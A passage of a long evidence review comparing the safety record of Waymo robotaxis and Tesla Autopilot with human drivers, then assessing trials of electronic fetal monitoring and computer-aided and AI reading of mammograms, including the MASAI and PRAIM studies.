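The gap is widest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists against 65. Rear-end crashes were reduced by a much smaller proportion, from an expected 169 to 88, presumably because a robotaxi can avoid hitting the car ahead but can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

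Some of the results for single cities are based on very few crashes. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

IIHS's independent study used a different method and found a similar overall result, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes (interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, an estimate based on just two crashes. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, though the interval includes zero difference. The study therefore shows no sign that robotaxis brake so abruptly that others hit them, as some people suspect. The estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but it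 was based on three crashes and its interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high, so it doesn't contradict the results from Waymo's much larger sample.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure comes from two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the human data support that. Injuries occurred in 53% of human drivers' recorded crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, so the San Francisco police probably record fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than human drivers'.

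Most operators publish little or no mileage, so their crashes per mile can't be calculated. Jang therefore compared the mix of crashes, using a language model to sort the companies' descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police reports. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one car turns across another's path, made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck from behind, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. The pattern was similar with Waymo left out, though the interval was very wide. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall than human drivers.

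### How far the objections go

The first doubt is that Waymo is assessing itself. Federal law requires the crash reports, anyone can download the data, and IIHS has done its own analysis, but the mileage comes only from Waymo, even in the IIHS analysis. Waymo would have to be overstating its miles more than fivefold to cancel an 82% reduction, which is hard to believe. The companies' descriptions of crashes are a more realistic worry. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but Jang's language model classified only 7 of them that way from the descriptions. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result.

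The choice of benchmark can change the figures a great deal. Waymo puts the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, and IIHS puts it at 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes explains a small part of the difference. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, since IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gives most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. That makes Waymo's benchmark easier to defend. But if IIHS's rate were right, Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco would shrink to about 64%, even after raising IIHS's rate to account for unreported crashes.

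Critics also object that average human drivers are a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or reckless. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average does not make a robotaxi "safe", and consider it equally legitimate to compare robotaxis with how well people could drive. Nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so nobody can directly calculate the crash rate for those miles. If bad driving caused half of all injury crashes but made up a negligible share of miles, Waymo would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes than the remaining drivers. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average.

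Newer cars might explain part of the result, since they are safer whoever drives them. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this with insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars built from 2018 to 2021. Claims against an insured car also indicate who was liable, which suggests that Waymo's cars seldom cause injuries. A journalist reached the same view in Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* after reading reports of 45 major crashes. The clearest exception was in Austin, where a front wheel came off.

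A better objection is that driverless taxis often have no passengers to injure. In IIHS's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang looked at crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human-driver crashes, 28% of the driverless ones, and 44% of those in which the driverless car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap in severity. They can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, though, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board.

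Empty driving also adds traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If that share held everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger, still 64% below the human rate. This comparison applies if each ride replaces an equally long drive in someone's own car. A ride that replaces a bus trip or a walk may prevent no car crashes, so any crashes the robotaxi has would be additional.

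Finally, the record covers only the conditions in which Waymo has operated. The cars in these comparisons drove on city streets, without snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo maps its roads in advance. The totals also combine every version of the software, so if a new version were worse than earlier ones, the cumulative average would be slow to show it.

### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla publishes crash figures for Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas with it off. Comparing cars of the same make removes some differences, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and they can take over when the road becomes difficult.

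Differences in road type alone can make a driving aid appear to prevent crashes, as an invented example shows. Suppose that cars crash 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, and that the aid changes neither rate. If 90% of the miles driven with the aid are on motorways, the overall rate with it is 0.28 crashes per million miles. If only 30% of the miles driven without it are on motorways, the rate without it is 0.76. The aid would appear to prevent 63% of crashes, even though it has no effect.

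Tesla's comparison with the US average is also flawed because the company counts crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, while the national figure includes many milder crashes and much older cars. Tesla accounts for most of the federal crash reports on driver-assistance systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this to its large fleet rather than a higher risk per mile. Without mileage by road type, neither Tesla's favourable ratio nor its large number of crash reports is strong evidence about whether Autopilot makes driving safer.

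### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and the hardest to measure. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were safer than people. At the US rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles with no deaths:

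miles needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ death rate = 3.0 ÷ 0.0109 per million miles = 275 million

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The authors concluded that road testing alone could not prove safety before the cars went on sale. Waymo (2026) had driven 220 million miles by the end of March and added about 50 million in the next three months, so it must have passed 275 million in July.

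Waymo's vehicles have been involved in fatal crashes, however. In January 2025, a Waymo was one of several vehicles in a San Francisco crash that killed a person. Reyes Law, a law firm that has examined the federal file, lists one more death between June 2025 and July 2026, in Tempe, Arizona. In August 2026, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported a third, in Dallas. Waymo was not blamed for the San Francisco crash, and Reyes Law knows of no death that anyone has formally found a Waymo to have caused. These three deaths are counted because a Waymo was involved, regardless of fault, so the human benchmark must also count involvement. IIHS's data imply that about 2.2 vehicles are involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven on surface streets in the areas it studied.

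Each death raises the distance needed before the fleet can claim to be safer at the same level of confidence:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, and human drivers would have been in about six over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. It points instead to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82%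 when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but Waymo ran the simulation on its own software.

There is no firm result on deaths, but the evidence suggests that Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo has had 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, and serious injuries are far more common than deaths. For its death rate to be higher than the human one, its serious crashes would have to be more than 20 times as deadly on average.

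### How safe people want the machines to be

People tend to want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu and colleagues (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from human-driven or self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the present one. Based on Waymo's injury figures, its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, which meets the first standard but falls far short of the hundredfold reduction.

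Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies, with 4,566 participants, on why people want driverless cars to be safer than the average driver. They found that people distrust algorithms, and that most also think they drive better than average. To someone who thinks that, a car as safe as the average driver seems less safe than driving themselves. Many overestimate their own driving, but a sober, careful driver really is safer than an average that includes drunk drivers, and would run a greater risk in a car that only matched that average.

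Fairness is another reason to demand more of driverless taxis, since a pedestrian gets no say in whether a company tests its software on the street. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" of tens of thousands of deaths a year. This is a fair objection to demanding perfection, but it has less force against requiring the vehicles to be safer than human drivers by a wide margin, which also protects the public if the safety estimate is too optimistic.

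RAND's best-known argument on the subject is that holding driverless cars to a high safety standard leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves modelled the effects of allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than average human drivers, or waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, because they prevented some deaths in the meantime and improved with use.

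The usual objection to replacing human drivers with cars that are only 10% safer is that a bad early record could set the technology back. As an invented example, suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region and that a car 90% safer will be ready in ten years. Switching to the 10% safer cars now would save 100 lives over the decade. But if public anger at the remaining 90 deaths a year led to a ban that delayed the better car by more than about 13 months, the policy would cause more deaths than it prevented. Detecting a 10% reduction in deaths also takes billions of miles of driving, so a regulator could easily approve a car that was actually worse than human drivers. Waymo cites the RAND study on its safety page, but it has less need of the argument for accepting a 10% improvement because it reports 82% fewer injury crashes.

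### What single incidents did to permits and recalls

According to Teoh and colleagues, two crashes were enough to shut down driverless programmes. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless operations that month and accused the company of lying about the footage, according to press coverage cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

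Cruise had released too little mileage data for IIHS to calculate its crash rate, so its cars may have been safer or more dangerous than human drivers when California suspended them. The suspension still seems justified, because every car in the fleet shared the software fault that made one drive off with a person under it, and because the regulator couldn't trust Cruise's other reports after finding its account of that crash unreliable.

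Scrutiny has found faults at Waymo too. The company recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 after minor collisions with barriers. In late 2025, the Austin school district reported around 20 cases in which Waymo cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children, some of them after the company had tried to fix the problem. Waymo issued a software recall that December. School bus cameras revealed the fault, which crash statistics would have missed because the cars hit nobody. Waymo's low crash rate was not a reason to ignore it.

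Other incidents drew more attention than they merited as evidence. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the company, the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6. The headline of Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) was wrong, since IIHS's data already included a collision between a driverless Waymo and a pedestrian before 2025. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, which was reasonable because investigators can use the camera record to determine whether the car should have slowed earlier near a school. But the collision alone is almost no evidence of how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers around children.

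eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes protests in San Francisco after Waymo cars killed animals, and a city supervisor's call for residents to vote on whether robotaxis may operate. Nobody keeps a count of the pets that human drivers kill, so there is nothing to compare these deaths with.

Federal rules still leave a similar gap in crash data. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders can count a fleet's crashes but only the company can show how rare they are. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, so its record can now support a claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage from every operator, by month and location. That would put the burden of proof on the companies, which have the data, and let outsiders assess a fleet's safety before its future depends on the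 response to a single crash.

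## Electronic fetal monitoring, adopted before the trials

An electronic fetal monitor records a baby's heart rate continuously during labour. It came into use in the 1960s, years before any large trial. Nearly 90% of American women now have it during labour, according to the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' guideline *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025). When researchers ran trials, they found fewer seizures among newborns and more caesareans, but no clear effect on deaths or cerebral palsy.

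### What the monitor records

If a baby goes short of oxygen for too long during labour, acid builds up in its blood. The baby may die or suffer brain damage, including cerebral palsy, a permanent disorder of movement. The brain helps control the heart rate, so a change in heart rate can be an early warning. Staff can then change the mother's position or stop the drugs that strengthen contractions. If that fails, they can deliver the baby quickly by caesarean, forceps or vacuum.

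One sensor on the mother's abdomen picks up the fetal heartbeat by ultrasound, and another measures her contractions. The machine draws both on one trace, the cardiotocograph. Staff check the baseline rate, which is normally 110 to 160 beats per minute, and how much it fluctuates. They also look for temporary rises, which are reassuring, and for falls that recur with the contractions.

The basic monitor only measures, so staff must interpret the trace. American guidelines sort traces into three categories. A normal trace is good evidence that the baby has enough oxygen at that moment. Fewer than 1% of traces are clearly abnormal. All other traces fall into a broad middle category that predicts little. Readers often disagree about the same trace, and some disagree with their own earlier readings.

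Before electronic monitoring, a midwife or nurse listened to the fetal heart at intervals with a trumpet-shaped stethoscope or, later, a hand-held ultrasound device. Guidelines still describe this method and recommend listening for a minute at least every 15 minutes in the first stage of labour and every five minutes in the second. Listening reveals the baseline heart rate and obvious falls, but not subtle changes in how the rate fluctuates.

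### Use rose before and after the main trial

Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues (2017) explain in *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* that hospitals adopted the monitor because they believed it would prevent deaths and brain injuries in otherwise healthy babies. The belief was reasonable, since someone who listens to the heartbeat for one minute in 15 can easily miss the start of a problem. The earliest trials in their review date from 1976, and the most important one from 1985.

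By 1980, 45% of pregnant women in the United States had electronic fetal monitoring, according to The New Republic's *Most Common Childbirth Practice in U.S. Is Unnecessary & Dangerous*. *ACOG Recommendations for Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (Coughlin and Huntzinger, 2005) gives later figures of 62% in 1988, 74% in 1992 and 85% in 2002. Much of the growth therefore came after the 1985 trial.

### What the trials found

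The 1985 Dublin trial randomly assigned 12,964 women to continuous monitoring or listening at intervals. Every woman had a midwife to herself. In the monitored group, staff could check a worrying trace by testing a drop of blood from the baby's scalp.

Twelve babies in the monitored group had seizures, compared with 27 in the other group, according to *The Dublin randomized controlled trial of intrapartum heart rate monitoring*, a summary by GFMER, a medical education foundation in Geneva. Three of the 12 died, as did six of the 27. Caesarean rates were similar, at 2.4% and 2.2%, but GFMER also reports that forceps deliveries were more common in the monitored group, at 8.2% compared with 6.3%.

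*Cerebral palsy among children born during the Dublin randomised trial* (Grant, O'Brien and colleagues, 1989) followed up the children at age four and found cerebral palsy in 0.18% of the monitored group and 0.15% of the other group. This was disappointing, because *Epidemiological principles for the evaluation of monitoring programs*, a later review of the trial, treats early seizures as the best-validated sign of preventable oxygen shortage. The results for seizures and cerebral palsy are compatible if most cerebral palsy begins before labour, as doctors now generally accept.

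*A prospective comparison of selective and universal electronic* (1986) compared two monitoring policies among about 35,000 women in Dallas. In some months, doctors monitored mainly high-risk labours, and in others they tried to monitor everyone. They monitored 37% of women in the selective months and 79% in the universal months. Universal monitoring led to slightly more caesareans for suspected fetal distress, and the babies did no better.

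Alfirevic and colleagues combined the trials for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Twelve trials compared continuous monitoring with listening. The table gives each outcome's risk ratio for monitoring relative to listening.

| Outcome | Rate with listening, per 1,000 | Births studied | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death around birth | 3 | 33,513 | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.23) |
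| Seizures | 3 | 32,386 | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.80) |
| Cerebral palsy | 3 | 13,252 | 1.75 (0.84 to 3.63) |
| Caesarean | 36 | 18,861 | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.07) |
| Forceps or vacuum | 102 | 18,615 | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.33) |

The alarming cerebral palsy figure depends heavily on a small trial of very premature babies and may well be due to chance. The seizure result is the most reliable of the five.

Alfirevic and colleagues calculate that staff would have to monitor 667 women to prevent one seizure, and that this would lead to 15 extra caesareans. In a hospital where 15% of women have caesareans without the monitor, it would lead to 61. The Dublin trial's figures are much more favourable, with 15 fewer seizures for 14 extra caesareans and 121 extra forceps deliveries, or about one caesarean and eight forceps deliveries per seizure prevented. Dublin supplied two-thirds of the women in the caesarean comparison,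 but smaller and more varied trials found much larger increases in caesareans. The number of extra operations per seizure prevented is therefore very uncertain, and probably depends on how readily a hospital operates.

### What the trials could not detect

The trials were too small to settle whether monitoring prevents deaths. If 300 babies in every 100,000 die with listening, the interval in the table allows for anything from 123 fewer deaths with the monitor to 69 more. A standard formula gives the size of trial needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

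women in each group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two groups. If monitoring cuts deaths from 3 to 2 per 1,000, the trial needs about 78,000 women in total. If monitoring cuts deaths by 14%, the best estimate from the existing trials, the trial needs about half a million. Finding no significant difference in 33,513 births is therefore weak evidence that monitoring saves no lives.

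ACOG cites an observational study of 1.7 million American births in which babies whose mothers had electronic fetal monitoring were less likely to die soon after birth. The study was large enough to detect a difference in deaths, but the women were not randomly assigned to monitoring, so those who went without it may have differed in other ways, for example by arriving at the hospital too late for it.

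The trials may also have understated the monitor's benefit on an ordinary ward. Most compared it with careful listening on a strict schedule, and in the Dublin trial every woman had her own midwife. A midwife looking after three women may miss some checks, leaving more problems for a monitor to catch. But a midwife that busy may also miss a warning on the trace. All but one of the trials are more than 30 years old, and equipment and training have changed since.

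### Why the monitor stayed

Fear of lawsuits is part of the explanation. Alfirevic and colleagues describe a synthesis of 11 studies in which maternity staff saw the trace as proof of the baby's condition that would protect them from criticism and litigation, though they recognised that it could give a false sense of security. The trace is also much more useful than notes made every 15 minutes for audits and for explaining a bad outcome to parents.

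The monitor also saves staff time. In the second stage of labour, listening for one minute in every five takes a fifth of a midwife's time, not counting note-taking. With monitors, one nurse can watch several women's traces on a central screen. WHYY's *A 100-year-old Germantown home will become a new birth center* describes an investigation by Sarah Kliff of The New York Times, who attributes the monitor's continued use to business and efficiency as well as lawsuits. A hospital might have to hire more midwives before it could give up its monitors.

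Staff are also more likely to be blamed for going without a monitor than for using one. If a baby dies after staff only listened to the heartbeat, the parents will ask whether a monitor would have shown the danger. A woman with complications from a caesarean prompted by a monitor can seldom tell if the operation was needless, and may believe that it saved her child.

Whether the trial evidence justifies a switch depends on which method a hospital already uses. Suppose a hospital will switch only if it can rule out a rise in deaths of more than 25%. A hospital that listens could adopt the monitor, because the interval for the risk ratio for deaths stops at 1.23. But a hospital that already has the monitor could not go back to listening, because the same data give a risk ratio of 1.16 for listening compared with the monitor, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.69. Even if the two methods were equally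 safe, ruling out a 25% rise would take a trial of about 170,000 women.

Still, a health service can keep the monitor from becoming universal. In the UK, continuous monitoring is not routine, and the health service's guidance has been to offer women at low risk monitoring by listening to the baby's heartbeat instead. *IMproving the practice of intrapartum electronic fetal heart rate MOnitoring with cardiotocography*, a British research protocol, lists some reasons for switching to the monitor, including fresh bleeding, high blood pressure and the use of oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions.

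ACOG's 2025 guideline is more guarded, permitting listening without making it the default. It says that listening "may be used" for low-risk women who are not receiving oxytocin, after discussion with the patient and if hospital protocols allow it, and adds that adequate staffing is important. The historian Jacqueline Wolf would go further and limit the monitor to high-risk pregnancies, partly to help Californian hospitals meet a target for fewer caesareans.

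Guidance in both countries treats high-risk women differently from low-risk women, but the trials found no clear difference between the groups in the monitor's relative effects on seizures or caesareans. The argument for treating them differently is that high-risk babies have more to gain. In the Dallas trial data, only 0.04% of babies in the listening group had seizures. If monitoring halved that rate, it would prevent one seizure for every 5,000 women monitored.

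Official advice may not be enough to change what doctors do. Birth Small Talk's *Nonsense-based CTG use* (2026) discusses a German study of insurance bills for births from 2020 to 2022, which criticised using the monitor on low-risk women before labour. Germany's maternity directives do not advise this. The blogger is a committed critic of the monitor, but billing records are a good way to see what doctors did.

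### Attempts to repair it

Researchers have tried to make the trace more useful by adding other measurements. One method analyses the electrical signal of the baby's heart, and early trials in England and Sweden suggested that it reduced operative deliveries. A later American trial with 11,108 women found no benefit. Bad outcomes occurred in 0.9% of births when staff could see the extra information and 0.7% when they could not. ACOG now recommends against using the method routinely.

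Software that reads the trace seemed a natural remedy for human inconsistency. *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of such software with 47,062 women in 24 British and Irish maternity units. All the women had the monitor, and half were randomly assigned to have a computer interpret the trace as well. The program graded abnormalities blue, yellow or red but did not tell staff what to do.

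In the computer group, 172 babies died or had serious problems that suggested a lack of oxygen, compared with 171 in the other group. The risk ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.25. Caesarean rates were also similar, at 24.4% and 23.8%, as was development at age two among the 6,707 children assessed. The trial had far too few deaths, seven and six, to compare the groups on deaths alone.

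Brocklehurst and colleagues had expected the program to help because they thought much poor care came from failing to spot abnormal traces. Expert reviewers looked at babies who had a bad outcome and acid in the blood, and judged that better care might have prevented the harm in 14 of 35 cases with the program and 13 of 36 without it. Most of these failures seemed to be wrong decisions made after staff had recognised the problem.

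The alerts were also hard to act on. Almost every woman's trace met the criteria for at least one alert, and three-quarters met the criteria for a yellow alert. An expert checked 473 traces with red alerts and found that only 58% of the alerts reflected a real concern about the baby. In 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's.

Critics point out that the same staff cared for both groups. According to *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, a review of monitoring methods, staff may have learned from the program and then read other traces better without it. That could have hidden a benefit, and a trial that assigned whole hospitals to one method or the other would have avoided the problem. But the program was meant to help most with staff who recognise patterns poorly however much training they get, and they would have learned little from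 it to use on other traces. Frasch, Evans and Steer (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of fetal heart rate monitoring*, also reject the idea that INFANT was a failed test. Steer was one of the trial's investigators. All three nevertheless agree that reliance on the heart rate alone has led to more caesareans without reducing cerebral palsy.

INFANT's program looked for the same features as staff do. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, a review of earlier systems, suggests that software needs to find signals people cannot see. Newer models learn from traces paired with babies' blood tests, but their accuracy is still modest. ACOG describes one that detects 79% of babies with dangerously acidic blood and correctly clears 78% of the rest. In INFANT, 1.9% of the babies tested had blood that acidic. At that rate, the model would flag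 about 2,300 of every 10,000 babies. About 150 of those flags would be correct, and the model would miss 40 babies with dangerously acidic blood.

*Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour* (2026) tested whether a computer model helps clinicians read traces. With the model, clinicians detected more babies with acidic blood and agreed with one another more often. With or without it, they correctly identified only about 60% of healthy babies. The improvements are encouraging, but INFANT had already shown that helping clinicians read traces does not necessarily lead to healthier babies. ACOG found no trial in which computer interpretation improved outcomes for newborns, and it recommends against relying primarily on such programs.

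### What evidence to ask for

The history of electronic fetal monitoring supports testing an aid's effect on patients before making it the default. Engineers could at least simulate how a TCAS instruction would change the distance between two aircraft, but nobody could simulate how a doctor would react to an ambiguous trace or how an earlier caesarean would affect the child. Those steps needed a trial, and much of the expected benefit seems to have been lost in them.

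Defenders of the monitor can fairly reply that seizures fell by half and that the trials could easily have missed a reduction in deaths. If hospitals in 1970 had demanded proof of fewer deaths, they might still not have it. But they could have asked for a trial that measured seizures and operations, since researchers in Dublin ran one with about 13,000 women. To prevent a seizure, many parents would probably accept Dublin's one extra caesarean and eight forceps deliveries, but far fewer might accept 61 caesareans.

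That choice also depends on how much long-term harm the seizures do, which is still unclear. Alfirevic and colleagues suggest tracing the babies from the original trials, most of whom are now in their thirties and forties, to find out whether preventing seizures affected their lives.

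## Computer reading of mammograms in breast screening

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer one every year or every few years to women without symptoms, and radiologists check the images for cancers that are still small. If an image looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests, sometimes including a biopsy. Screening finds cancer in about four to seven of every 1,000 women, so radiologists look mostly at healthy breasts and can miss the rare tumour. European guidelines call for two radiologists to read every image independently, while in the United States usually only one radiologist reads each image.

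Companies have sold software to help read mammograms since 1998. Like the fetal monitor in maternity wards, the early programs became standard in American clinics before anyone had tested them on a large scale. They made little difference to the number of cancers found. Newer AI programs have done better in European studies, including a randomised trial with about 106,000 women.

### Marks on the image, and a payment for using them

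The early programs, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), marked spots on a mammogram that looked like cancer. The radiologist read the image first, then looked at the marks and decided whether any justified a recall.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, an early laboratory study, tested CAD on old mammograms from 31 women whose cancer had appeared after a normal screening result and 89 women without cancer. CAD placed 340 marks, nearly three per woman. It marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 women and placed at least one mark in 73 of the 89 women without cancer. With CAD, 19 radiologists identified cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but they also recalled women without cancer in 24% of readings instead of 17%.

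The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying more for readings with CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients, and CAD was costing over $400 million a year. The higher payment seems to have done much more than the approval to make CAD the default.

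Fenton, Taplin and Carney published the first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary clinics in 2007. It covered 43 American clinics from 1998 to 2002, and seven of them installed CAD in that period. With CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women and ordered 20% more biopsies, but the number of cancers they found per 1,000 mammograms rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports the researchers' estimate that each additional cancer found with CAD came with 156 needless recalls and 14 needless biopsies.

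Seven clinics are a small sample, and their radiologists were still getting used to the software. Yee, in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, describes a 2008 study that reached the opposite conclusion and found only a small rise in recalls.

Lehman and colleagues then examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared about 91% of healthy women either way. The results were the same when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so inexperience with CAD did not explain the lack of benefit.

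The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their readings, which left little unassisted work to compare. But automation bias could explain a lower detection rate with CAD. In an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to act on a visible tumour if CAD had not marked it.

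False marks were probably part of the problem too. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists have to dismiss nearly every mark, so they can easily dismiss one that shows a real cancer.

### How the MASAI trial divided the reading

Modern programs learn from large collections of past mammograms with known outcomes. The MASAI trial in Malmö, Sweden, used one both to mark suspicious areas and to decide how many radiologists should read each examination. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the program scored each examination from 1 to 10, and that one radiologist read those with scores up to 9 while two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

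Radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group, which implies that only about one examination in eight had a second reader. For most women in that group, a computer's assessment therefore replaced a second radiologist's. MASAI tested both changes together, so it can't separate the effect of the computer's marks from the effect of removing the second reader.

In the interim analysis of 80,033 women that Sánchez describes, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports a later analysis in which they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase.

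### Why the trial counted interval cancers

The researchers chose interval cancers as their main measure, rather than the number of cancers found at screening. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. If a single radiologist with AI missed dangerous tumours, many of them would turn up as interval cancers. A fall in interval cancers would also show that some of the extra cancers found at screening would soon have caused trouble. Deaths matter more, but they are rarer and can take many years to occur.

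*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (about 93 women). The rate was 12% lower with AI (risk ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

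MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%, and it only just succeeded, since two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit for the risk ratio past 1.20. The result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely but does not show that AI reduces them. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to confirm a 12% reduction, according to the formula for trial size from the fetal monitoring trials.

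A 20% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women. Accepting that possibility makes sense only if the programme gains something in return, and here it saves radiologists' time and probably diagnoses some women earlier. The trial also gives some reassurance about the most worrying tumours. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without, and 38 interval cancers with AI had grown beyond the smallest size category, compared with 48 without. Both counts were lower with AI, though the trial was not designed to test these differences.

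### A larger study in which radiologists chose

Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI, but it did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 examinations at 12 screening sites. A program from Vara, a company that employs some of the paper's authors, tagged 57% of the examinations as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they cleared an image that the program rated highly suspicious, and showed them where to look.

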